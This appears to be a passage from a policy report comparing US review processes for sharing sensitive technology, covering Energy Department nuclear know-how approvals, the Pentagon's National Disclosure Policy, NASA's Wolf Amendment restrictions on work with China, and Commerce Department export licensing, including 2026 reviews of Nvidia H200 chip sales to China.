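The need for other agencies' views explains only part of the delay, because the two stages inside the Energy Department were also slow, and the final one had the longest median time. But some final reviews ran long because another agency had attached conditions, as the Defense Department did in 2010. Foreign policy also caused delays. NNSA suspended an application to send fuel specifications to Russia after the war in Georgia in August 2008, and cooperation did not resume until 2010.

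GAO's audit covers only successful applications. The department denied none in those years, but the sample leaves out companies that withdrew or never applied. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if the work would need a specific authorisation. Industry representatives complained that waits were unpredictable as well as long, because a company can plan around a long wait if it knows the length in advance.

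The average wait for approval rose from 130 days in the 1990s to almost 400 by the late 2010s, according to a study by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced nuclear energy. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, publicised the result in *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*. The institute's members want faster approvals, so it had an interest in the finding, but the figures came from Energy Department records and are broadly consistent with GAO's. A few very long cases can push an average well above the median.

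Since then the department has reported improvement. The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019) put processing times for approved applications in fiscal year 2018 more than 40 per cent below the previous year's. The average that year was eight months. The next two annual reports both gave nine:

| | Fiscal year 2019 | Fiscal year 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications closed | 48 | 30 |
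| Approved | 24 | 15 |
| Denied | 4 | 4 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 15 | 10 |
| Returned without a decision | 5 | 1 |
| Average time for approvals | 9 months | 9 months |

The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2020) attributed the 2019 figure to three Chinese cases that had been on hold until the government settled its policy on nuclear trade with China. Without them, the average was six months. The 2021 report said the department had cut processing times by nearly half since 2016. That implies an average of about a year and a half in 2016, so the comparison starts from a very slow year. Nine months is still roughly twice the 1990s average.

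The department starts counting only when it has all the necessary information, so these averages exclude the time an applicant spends answering questions before then.

Only half of the applications closed in each year were approved, although the department formally refused just four a year. Some companies surely withdrew because a deal fell through, and others may have withdrawn after learning that a refusal was likely. The reports do not separate the two groups, so the low number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict the review is.

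The law requires an annual report on these reviews, but the latest with figures in wide circulation covers fiscal year 2020, and the Energy Department posted it in June 2021. Without newer figures, it is hard to judge the 30-day deadline for deciding each application that President Trump set in a May 2025 order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). The 30 days start only after the Energy Department finishes its own analysis, and they exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's concurrence or a foreign government's assurances. The Energy Department could therefore meet the deadline on every application while exporters still waited many months.

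### Errors and enforcement

It is much harder to find out how often the process approves something it should not. The clearest evidence, GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports*, dates from 1986. It examined 11 approvals from 1980 to 1983 that involved sensitive facilities abroad, including lasers for uranium enrichment research. In eight of them, the Energy Department had not checked whether the export included sensitive nuclear technology, the category subject to the strictest legal tests. The department had no procedure for that check until 1983.

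The missing check that the auditors found does not prove that sensitive technology went abroad. But State's concurrence had been required since 1978, and that requirement had not led the Energy Department to make the check. A second agency can easily miss a problem if the file it receives does not mention it. GAO also found seven unpublished analyses that the department had allowed companies to export under a general authorisation for information on sensitive facilities.

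By 2014 the main weakness was oversight after approval. Department of Energy officials told GAO that they analysed fewer than one in ten exporters' reports in depth, and that the department had never taken formal action over a violation. They also had not kept records of all the advice they gave companies about what the regulation covered, so the department could not be sure its answers were consistent. Almost no violations were known, possibly because there was so little checking.

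The Department of Energy now logs enquiries, and Congress has given it the power to fine violators, which its lawyers had concluded it lacked. According to the department's *Part 810 Conference* page, the Secretary signed the rule on fines in December 2022. By 2025 the maximum fine was $127,973 per violation. That is small compared with a reactor contract, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately, and wilful violators can go to prison. The department did not adopt GAO's proposal to choose reports for closer study according to risk, arguing that the general authorisations already take risk into account.

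Under the U.S. Code's *Interagency review of applications*, the Energy Department must report each year on whether Chinese and Russian recipients of American civil nuclear technology are keeping to their terms. The Director of National Intelligence must tell the department and Congress within 30 days of finding credible evidence that any country has diverted such technology to a military programme.

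### Agreements for civil nuclear trade

Part 810 covers know-how. To export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, American companies also need a framework agreement between the two governments under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2024). The agreement sets the terms of trade but does not guarantee any particular sale. Companies can share know-how without one, because an agreement is only one of ten factors the Secretary of Energy considers. In the late 2010s the Energy Department authorised American companies to answer a Saudi request for information on reactors within 45 days, long before the two governments had an agreement.

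The State Department negotiates nuclear cooperation agreements and needs the Energy Department's concurrence, the reverse of their roles in approving a company's transfers. State must also consult the NRC, and by custom it consults the Defense Department. The President must then find that the agreement will promote the common defence and security without "unreasonable risk", the same test that applies to sharing weapon data.

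President Bush sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia in May 2008 and withdrew his finding in support of it that September, after the war in Georgia. President Obama sent the agreement back in May 2010. Congress asked GAO whether the agencies had had enough time to review State's proliferation assessment and its classified annexes. GAO's *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010) recommended that State ensure enough time for the review, define the intelligence agencies' role and make sure that officials considered conflicting views before an agreement went to the President. State did not write procedures for the review until August 2010, three months after the resubmission.

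The follow-up showed how much an agency's formal power matters. Energy officials said they could be sure of enough time for review because their Secretary must sign each agreement before the President sees it. The Defense Department, which State consults only by custom, reported no problems with the next two agreements but had no data on how long it had been given to review them. Congress strengthened the intelligence agencies' position in 2012 by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to attach an analysis of the other country's export controls to every assessment. State did not adopt the recommendation on conflicting views, and as of August 2014 its officials considered the existing procedures sufficient.

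While the Saudi agreement was in draft, Reuters reported that the United States was removing guardrails from it. The law requires only the Energy Department's concurrence, and the department had promoted the deal. An objection from Defense or the NRC could not have stopped it.

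## What must be shown before military secrets are shared, or space research is done with China?

The National Disclosure Policy lets officials give classified military information to a foreign government if the benefit justifies the risk. The Wolf Amendment sets a stricter test for NASA, the US space agency, which may not work one-to-one with China unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies that it poses "no risk" of passing on sensitive technology or data. NASA has certified fewer than 50 activities with China since 2011, while the Defense Department reviews about 7,000 foreign arms sales cases a year for sensitive technology and approves most of them. The difference is partly because of the stricter test and partly because most of the arms buyers are allies or partners.

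### Five criteria for sharing military secrets

Classified military information is information that the Defense Department produces or controls and marks Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A presidential directive makes the Secretaries of State and Defense jointly responsible for the policy on releasing it. The policy does not cover nuclear weapon data or national intelligence, which have their own rules.

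The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive that is still among the governing rules, sets five criteria. A release must meet all of them:

1. It fits American foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. It fits American military security. For example, losing control of advanced technology must not be an "unreasonable risk" to the American military position.
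3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain benefits "at least equivalent to the value of the information disclosed".
5. The release includes only what its purpose requires. A country buying a missile can have the operating manuals but not the production know-how.

"Unreasonable risk" is also the standard for sharing nuclear weapon data, but here the directive adds that officials should strike a "proper balance" between helping allies and keeping secrets. They must also consider what would happen if the technology leaked, "regardless of the intended recipient", so an ally's trustworthiness is not enough to justify sharing it.

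The fourth criterion is probably the easiest to meet, although it looks the strictest. Nobody can measure the value of a secret exactly, and the directive counts a stronger ally as a benefit, which would cover almost any sale to a friendly country. In the 1990s, though, officials did not consider economic benefit enough by itself, nor, normally, the hope of staying on good terms with the recipient.

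The recipient government must then agree not to pass the information to a third country without written American permission, to report any leak, and to let American security experts visit to discuss how it protects secrets.

### Standing permission

Officials can approve most releases without asking another agency. Charts set the highest classification of information that each country may receive in each of eight categories, such as equipment already in service, research and development, and production know-how. An authorised official may release their own organisation's information up to that level if the release meets the five criteria. The charts are classified Secret, and so is any comparison between two countries' entries. This presumably avoids offending allies who rank below their neighbours, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much the charts allow.

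In arms sales, according to GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a foreign disclosure officer in the Army, Navy or Air Force checks whether an existing policy or an earlier release covers the request. One official estimated that over 70 per cent of cases continue existing sales, such as updates to equipment the buyer already has, and officers approve these themselves. The other cases need some further review, and a few go to specialist committees for particular technologies, including stealth, night vision and satellite navigation. If any of those reviewers refuses, the request fails, although officials often redesign the package to remove what caused the objection.

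The directive also requires officials to get authorisation before they make a proposal that could lead to a release, so that nobody creates a "false impression" of American willingness to share. This prevents a familiar tactic, in which a department makes an offer abroad and then tells its reviewers that a refusal would embarrass the country.

The rules are looser during actual or imminent fighting, when a senior American commander may share information up to Top Secret with an allied force taking part in the operation. The commander reports the release afterwards, and the Pentagon decides whether to limit further sharing.

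### Exceptions and the committee vote

If the Air Force wants to show an ally Secret research data on a missile, but the ally's chart allows nothing above Confidential, the Air Force needs an exception from the National Disclosure Policy Committee. The State Department, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the three military departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff have a vote on every case. The Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several defence offices have normally voted only on cases that directly concern them.

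The Air Force must explain how the release meets each criterion. Under the directive, it is not enough to write that the recipient cooperates with the United States, or that nobody knows of a leak from earlier releases. If technology is involved, the request must cover how easily someone could copy the item by taking it apart, whether the recipient has the skill to do so, and whether similar technology is available elsewhere. It must also include the views of the American embassy and the regional military commander, and the directive notes that many cases stall because nobody obtained them.

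Committee members have ten working days to respond. Under the 1990s procedure, if the vote was split, the chair, who represents the Secretary of Defense, had ten working days to propose a decision. That decision became final unless a dissenting department appealed to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense within another ten working days.

The State Department therefore had less power over these releases than it has over civil nuclear exports, which it can block. It could escalate a disagreement to the Secretary of Defense, whose own department usually wants the release. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary can also grant exceptions on their own, and the committee's other members and the National Security Council learn of them afterwards. In practice, officials may well avoid overruling a determined State Department, but the committee's votes are not public.

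Independence within the Pentagon matters more as a result. According to the Defense Technology Security Administration's archived page *National Disclosure Policy Committee*, the director of that agency, which guards military technology, chairs the committee, and the agency's staff run it. The agency used to report to the Pentagon's policy office. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that it and the agency that manages arms sales would move to the office responsible for buying weapons, in order to remove delays (DefenseScoop, 2025). Airforce Technology's *Pentagon consolidate DSCA and DTSA to speed up arms sales, boost industry* explains that negotiators could spend years on a sale only for the technology agency to hold it up at the last minute. It also warns that the move may reduce outside scrutiny. If the agency's director still chairs the committee, the official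 responsible for protecting military secrets now reports to the office that wants to sell equipment containing them.

### Cryptographic equipment

Cryptographic equipment and techniques have a separate approval process. Under the 1992 directive, an interagency committee on the security of government communications can release classified equipment and information in its field without going to the National Disclosure Policy Committee. Signals intelligence, gathered by intercepting other countries' communications, had its own committee under the head of the CIA. These rules apply to the government's own secrets, so they would not normally cover a weakness in an encryption method that an AI company found on its own.

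For arms sales, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, leads the communications security review. The review has no set deadline. The NSA aims to finish within ten days, according to a 2024 Pentagon report that GAO cites, but complicated cases take longer. A refusal alone can hold up a whole weapon system. In one example from GAO, the disclosure committee and the stealth reviewers have approved an item, but the communications security reviewers have not. Officials might then look for a different radio or encryption device to put in it.

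There is good reason to treat cryptography separately, because a flaw in a shared code could expose everyone who uses it, while an ally that loses a missile exposes only that missile's secrets. Expertise in codes is also concentrated in the NSA, so other agencies could add little to its technical judgement. The disadvantage is that the NSA has reason to be cautious and loses little when a sale is late.

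### Speed and staffing

GAO found that the Pentagon's reviews generally work well, but its evidence came mostly from the officials who run them. The Defense Department was still developing standard measures of how long reviews take, so officials had only their own experience to rely on. Six of the ten defence organisations surveyed for the 2024 report had missed review deadlines. The Navy was an estimated 126 staff short for this work. Part of the problem is that fees from arms sales may not pay for the staff who decide what to release.

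The war in Ukraine showed that much of the delay comes from how officials set priorities. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, they finished some reviews in weeks that would normally have taken a year, and a few in hours. They did this by working overtime and setting aside other countries' requests, so the same speed may not be possible for every review. State Department officials told GAO that speeding up the process is potentially dangerous because it is hard to do without weakening the process.

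No agency is in charge of the whole process. The disclosure committee cannot dictate how a military department or another review group decides a case, and defence officials described the arrangement to GAO as "hydra-headed". Some staff lack the clearance to read why a request failed, which makes it difficult to fix the request or tell the ally what went wrong.

### Section 1086 and the reforms

Congress ordered changes in section 1086 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, carries the full text. The Secretary of Defense had 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to produce a framework for revising the rules on technology transfer and foreign disclosure. It must include:

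- guidelines for balancing the protection of secrets against the need to share them
- recommendations for updating the National Disclosure Policy for new technologies, including AI, quantum technologies, hypersonic weapons and autonomous systems
- ways to speed up approvals, and a plan to consolidate them
- measures of how well the policies help allies while protecting American technology
- a yearly audit of licence applications that officials denied because of these policies.

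Within a year of sending the framework to Congress, the Secretary must order the military departments and the review committees to revise their policies in line with it. Officials must also consult the defence industry at least every six months.

The audit covers only refusals, so it can show that officials were too cautious but will not find a release they should have stopped. Industry has a similar interest in refusals, since companies hear about lost sales but rarely about leaked secrets. The directive requires defence organisations to report and assess any compromise of information given to a foreign government, but those assessments are generally classified. Congress will therefore get regular, publishable evidence of excessive caution and much less evidence of mistaken releases.

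It is unclear whether the Pentagon has given Congress the framework. GAO's review, published on 26 June 2026, covered a different set of reforms, from the Pentagon's 2024 report and an executive order that President Trump signed in April 2025. By May, officials had completed 26 of the 33 planned actions and expected to finish the rest in November. One remaining problem was how to settle stuck cases, and officials were creating a senior group to do this. The Pentagon's 2024 study had found no statute or regulation that prevented effective decisions, which suggests that staffing and coordination are the larger obstacles.

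### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is a clause in the annual spending law that funds NASA. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, wrote it in 2011, and Congress has renewed it every year since. He justified it by citing China's human rights record and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for military use.

The broad wording covers planning a joint project as well as carrying one out. According to the text quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, NASA may not use the money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme, order or contract for working "bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities. The same ban on bilateral work applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

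Congress can lift the ban for a particular activity by passing a new law. The other way out is certification. U.S. Congress' *Frank Wolf Space Security Act* (2025), a bill to make the amendment permanent, sets out the test. After consulting the FBI, NASA must certify that the activity will:

- "pose no risk of resulting in the transfer of technology, data, or other information" that matters to national or economic security
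- "not involve knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

NASA must send the certification to the relevant committees of Congress and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, and include the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, location and timing. The committees do not have to approve the activity, so it can go ahead if they do not respond.

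Under the wording of the bill, NASA certifies that an activity is safe and only has to consult the FBI. Accounts of the law often overstate the FBI's role. The House Select Committee on China, for example, wrote in *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (May 2026) that the FBI itself makes the certification. The amendment is an unusual approval requirement because the agency that wants to cooperate also makes the finding about risk. However, NASA would be unlikely to certify "no risk" over an FBI objection, because it would face trouble with Congress if anything went wrong.

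### Fewer than 50 certifications

In February 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked NASA how many waivers and certifications it had issued. NASA reported fewer than 50 in the law's history, or about three a year, covering conferences, bilateral meetings, research, and science and aeronautics cooperation. The committee did not publish a list, so readers cannot tell which proposals passed or how many NASA rejected. The Washington Examiner's *Congress investigates NASA over funding 'bilateral collaboration' with CCP* reports that the two chairmen also asked the FBI for the number and outcome of requests since fiscal year 2015.

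*A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, an article in the space industry publication Payload, slightly overstates the law's effect when it concludes that the law has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies. Some of the certifications were for bilateral meetings, though three certifications a year is very few for an agency of NASA's size.

Researchers outside NASA have little chance to ask for a waiver. A university applying for a NASA grant promises not to work bilaterally with China, even if no money changes hands, unless NASA has told it that the agency is seeking a waiver. A scientist who wants a Chinese co-author must therefore persuade NASA to seek one.

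### The committee's search for violations

Committee staff looked for violations by searching the Dimensions database of research publications for papers that credited NASA in their funding acknowledgements and whose authors all worked at institutions in the United States or China. They read the author lists and acknowledgements, and kept papers that cited a NASA grant number or stated that NASA had funded the work. They excluded papers that only used NASA's public data and those with very long author lists.

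The search found over 2,000 papers from the past ten years, and the committee considered "hundreds" of them actual or potential violations, but it gave no exact number. Its case studies include a 2025 paper on robot swarms by researchers at Marshall University in West Virginia and Peking University, and a 2026 paper on satellite images co-written by a researcher at NASA headquarters.

The most serious cases involve false or missing disclosures. In December 2024 the University of Delaware settled civil allegations that it caused NASA to break the law by failing to disclose a professor's Chinese university post, talent programme membership and research funding. The committee also alleges that Arizona State and Stanford falsely certified their compliance on a current grant. One researcher on that project held a position at a subsidiary of China's main nuclear weapons research complex. In 2022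 Ohio State reached a settlement over undisclosed foreign support. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the Wolf Amendment, but the committee infers that it was probably an issue.

Comparing hundreds of papers with fewer than 50 certifications shows that people rarely sought permission, but not that hundreds of sensitive transfers took place. Many of the papers are on subjects such as tides and air pollution, and the results were published for anyone to read. The committee answers that working together passes on unpublished know-how, and that some of the Chinese institutions belong to the country's defence research system. Those points are strongest for subjects such as hypersonics and swarms, and much weaker for tides.

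### Replies to the committee

NASA did not dispute the main criticism. The committee said the agency had acknowledged weaknesses, opened a research security office and begun using software to look for problems. In the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026), Moolenaar praised NASA's cooperation. Northwestern University soon told its staff that NASA would withhold further funding instalments from projects that still involved people affiliated with China or a Chinese entity.

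Universities have generally argued that they already have disclosure forms, export control offices and training, that violations are rare, and that more rules would discourage useful collaboration. The committee calls these safeguards "largely performative", because the forms rely on researchers to report their own ties and universities rarely check them.

Ropes & Gray, which advises universities, raised more specific objections. A researcher may do the work at an American university, move to a Chinese one and then publish, listing both employers. The paper would look like a bilateral project although no joint work with China took place. NASA may also fund half of a scientist's time while the scientist spends the other half on unrelated work with Chinese colleagues. The committee applies a "strong presumption" that a paper crediting NASA and listing Chinese co-authors reports work done under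 the grant, and its method cannot easily distinguish these cases from joint work that the grant did fund.

The firm also questioned whether the law covers universities. The law names "China or any Chinese-owned company". NASA's guidebook for applicants did not define those words to include Chinese universities until February 2021, but the committee's search goes back to 2015. Researchers who published in the first half of that period had less warning than the committee's criticism implies. NASA's reading is reasonable, since the state controls most Chinese universities, but a clear definition in the law would settle the matter.

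Others object to the law itself. In the debate Payload covered, Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that export controls already protect sensitive technology and that the amendment prevents small, gradual steps towards cooperation. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies replied that the Chinese military is intertwined with the country's space programme, including work at prominent universities. Export controls weaken the case for banning harmless projects, but they help less with informal research ties because they largely exempt fundamental research.

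### Making the ban permanent

The ban is a clause in a yearly spending act, so it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. Representative Daniel Webster of Florida introduced the Frank Wolf Space Security Act in July 2025 to make the ban permanent law, and the bill went to the House science committee. It would keep the same "no risk" test but apply to all federal funds, while the current clause covers only money from the annual act. Since Congress has renewed the clause for 15 years under both parties, the bill would mainly make the ban harder to drop.

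Moolenaar proposed a different approach in May 2026. His SIRA Act, with Senator Jim Banks, would forbid anyone working on a federally funded research award from doing research with organisations on US government restricted lists, or with people affiliated with them. It would apply to every science agency, but it would restrict research based on who the partner is, without requiring anyone to certify a project's risk. Checking a partner against a list is easier than applying a "no risk" standard, but the list won't cover dangerous partners until officials add them.

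### Weighing the risk, or ruling it out

| | National Disclosure Policy | Wolf Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Release of classified military information | Any bilateral activity with China that uses NASA funds |
| Test | Benefit must at least match the value of the information, and the risk must be reasonable | "No risk" of a sensitive transfer |
| Who decides | The organisation that owns the information, or the committee for exceptions | NASA, after consulting the FBI |
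| If nobody answers | The release waits | Congress's silence lets the activity proceed after 30 days |
| Who can overrule a refusal | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Congress, by passing a law |

A balancing test gives officials a defence if something goes wrong. If an ally leaks the manual for an American radar, the officer who approved the release can point to the stronger ally that the United States gained. An official who certified "no risk" has no such defence, because any leak makes the certificate look false. If NASA and China's space agency wanted to exchange tracking data to stop two spacecraft from colliding, a balancing test would let officials weigh the value of the spacecraft against whatever the data revealed. Under the Wolf test, they can consider only the information revealed.

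NASA has certified some activities even though a literal reading of "no risk" would rule out nearly every conversation between scientists, so officials must be reading it as something closer to "negligible risk". A conference with a public agenda could plausibly meet that standard, but joint engineering work almost never could.

It is unclear from the numbers how much of the gap comes from the test, because China is a rival and a balancing test would also refuse it most military technology. The choice of test probably matters most for the ordinary open science covered by the Wolf Amendment, where the risk is often small and the possible benefit is real. The amendment applies only to bilateral work, so a NASA-funded team that adds a French laboratory to a project with a Chinese university may fall outside the ban, even if the Chinese partner learns the same things.

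## How do US agencies review a commercial export licence?

An American company that wants to export a controlled dual-use item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may then review the application. None of them has a veto, but a department that objects can take the case through a series of committees as far as the President. If a department does not answer within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection. By contrast, the Energy Department cannot authorise a transfer of civil nuclear know-how unless State agrees.

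The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the review procedure comes from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995 (*Administration of Export Controls*, Federal Register, 1995). The Act endorses that procedure only as a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion (*Administration of export controls*, U.S. Code, 2018). A President could change the order's 90-day limit by issuing another order, although officials and exporters often call the limit statutory. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company cannot rely on it to sue over a missed deadline.

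### Reviewers and the silence rule

State, Defense and Energy may each review any application, and BIS can ask other departments for their views. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the regulation that implements the order, lists each department's main concerns. Defense focuses on items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range, including missile technology and sanctions, and Justice is concerned with encryption. A department can tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types of application, and BIS then decides those without that department's review.

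BIS has nine days from registering an application to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. A reviewing department then has 10 days to request anything else it needs and 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them, or its recommendation is treated as no objection. The procedure favours the exporter, since a recommendation to approve needs no such justification.

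The 90-day limit on reviewing an application pauses while agencies question the applicant, check the foreign buyer or seek assurances from its government, among other reasons. A case can therefore take much longer than 90 days without breaking the rules.

The silence rule also covers only the reviewing departments, so the order does not grant the licence if BIS itself does not decide. BIS is supposed to resolve every case or refer it to the President within 90 days, but an application that it neither decides nor refers stays pending, and the exporter cannot ship.

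### The ladder of appeal

When the reviewing departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, and a department that dislikes the result can appeal from there.

| Stage | Members | How it decides | Time to decide | Time to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from each department | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides alone | 14 days | 5 days |
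| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote | 11 days | 5 days |
| President | | The President decides | No limit | |

With BIS's nine days and the departments' 30, these steps add up to 90 days. If nobody appeals in time, the latest decision is final.

The Commerce Department chairs all three committees. It has the most power at the lowest one, where its official can overrule the other departments after hearing their views. At the higher two, it has one vote, like the other departments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies attend without a vote.

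The 1995 order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. Four votes normally remain, so a tie is possible, and the order has no rule for breaking one.

A Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal to the advisory committee, and the head of the department must sign any later appeal. This keeps minor disputes away from the cabinet, but it also means a licensing officer with a sound objection needs a superior willing to argue with Commerce.

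The procedure falls between the consultation and concurrence described earlier. Commerce cannot ignore a well-founded objection, as it could if it only had to consult. But a department that objects alone will lose every vote, and then only the President can stop the licence.

### An invented application

Suppose a Californian company wants to send data for designing an advanced chip to an engineering firm in Vietnam, and that the transfer needs a licence. BIS registers the application on 2 March 2026. These are the latest dates the order allows if nothing stops the clock:

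1. **11 March:** BIS refers the application to State, Defense and Energy.
2. **10 April:** State recommends approval if the firm keeps the data on a separate, secure network. Defense recommends denial because the firm shares engineers with a Chinese company, and cites the regulation it relies on. Energy does not reply, so it counts as having no objection.
3. **24 April:** The Operating Committee has met, and the Californian company has put its case in person. The chair approves the licence with State's condition.
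4. **29 April:** An Assistant Secretary of Defense appeals.
5. **10 May:** The advisory committee votes three to one for the licence.
6. **15 May:** The Secretary of Defense appeals by letter to the Secretary of Commerce, who chairs the Review Board.
7. **26 May:** The Board also votes three to one for the licence.
8. **31 May:** The Secretary of Defense appeals to the President on the ninetieth day.

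The licence would normally let the Vietnamese firm share the data with its permanent, regular employees of any nationality. Defense might therefore settle early for a condition that excludes Chinese engineers. Reviewing departments can recommend approval with conditions, which is often a more realistic aim than a refusal.

If Defense won instead, BIS would send the company a letter within five days saying that it intended to deny the licence and giving its reasons as far as security allowed. The company would have 20 days to respond. The denial would become final on the 45th day unless BIS decided otherwise, and the company could then appeal within BIS.

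Weapons exports follow a simpler route than dual-use goods. The State Department controls exports of items on the U.S. Munitions List, according to the fact sheet in Visual Compliance's *Executive Order 13637 Administration of Reformed Export Controls*. The Defense Department advises on applications, but State decides. The department responsible for foreign relations therefore leads on weapons, while Commerce, which also promotes American trade, leads on dual-use goods.

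### Applications, approvals and waiting times

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that fiscal year. The bureau called this expeditious because it was well under 90 days, and noted that the government had shut down for 43 days late in the year. In fiscal year 2023, it processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 per cent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

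BIS puts the average review time for 2024 at 60 days, so most of the increase came before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Critics of the current leadership usually compare 2025 with 2023, which includes that earlier increase. The main change after he returned was in the number of decisions. The treatment of the most sensitive cases may also have changed, which an overall average can hide.

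The body of the 2025 report gives no totals for approvals or denials, so the latest widely cited approval rate is the 85 per cent from 2023. Approval rates also depend on whether they include applications that BIS returns without a decision, often because the exporter has not supplied enough information. *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that counting these cases lowers the approval rate for China by 20 percentage points.

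According to the report, BIS granted only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025 for companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. The report says the Biden administration granted over 2,100, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, and accuses that administration of "rubber-stamping" applications. The periods differ in length, but not by nearly enough to explain the drop.

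### Reported delays in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, BIS marked some new applications "Hold Without Action". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025), BIS later sent some of them to other departments, but lawyers believed it was still holding sensitive cases, such as those involving advanced technology for China.

*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected answers from 31 exporters between January and March 2026. Two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry. Of those who gave review times, 56 per cent reported an average of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent were within the 90-day limit. Companies that mainly exported to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. Several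 companies said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was holding Chinese cases at the final stage until its leadership gave policy guidance.

These figures do not necessarily contradict BIS's average of 62 days. The survey reached companies through three trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer. It also concentrated on the most sensitive goods. BIS's average covers only applications it has processed, so one that has waited a year is not counted until BIS processes it. Stopping work on hard cases could even lower the average.

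A July 2026 letter to BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cited reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely and said the Commerce Department had lost about 20 per cent of its staff. Exporters also seem to trust BIS less than they trust its partner agencies. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 30 per cent of respondents believed that BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 per cent for other export control agencies, such as those in the Defense and Energy Departments.

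If companies are right that cases stall with BIS's leaders, interagency review is not the main cause of the worst delays. The 30-day silence rule stops State or Defense from blocking an application by ignoring it, but Commerce faces no equivalent penalty for delay.

### Advanced chips for China: January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a 25 per cent fee. The H200 was then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, and the United States had never allowed its sale to China. Commerce sent the first licence applications to State, Defense and Energy for review only after the announcement, according to The Standard's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China*. An administration official said the review was "not some perfunctory box we are checking".

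Chris McGuire, a White House security official under President Biden, said he could not imagine how the four departments could certify that the sales served national security. But Executive Order 12981 does not require them to certify anything, and the three departments other than Commerce could satisfy it by not responding for 30 days.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Until then BIS had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse. The rule introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips below two limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth, which cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

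- exports will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot reach the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

The exporter must also list any remote users tied to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Without the certification, the presumption of denial still applies.

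The first two conditions would keep chips available to American companies, but they do not address what a Chinese buyer might do with the chips it receives. The reviewing departments have to consider that, and they no longer start from a presumption of denial. The rule kept the same reviewers but changed the standard they apply, which probably mattered more to the outcome.

Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Commerce had finished its analysis but State wanted tougher restrictions on how China could use the chips. Reuters could not verify the account, but it fits the normal practice that a former Commerce official described in a February report carried by LexisNexis. Under that practice, Commerce circulates a licence with proposed conditions, the other departments agree on them, and the applicant can then suggest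 changes, which go back to the departments.

A Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China by 24 February. By mid-May the department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. No chips had shipped, because the Chinese government had told Chinese companies to pause their orders.

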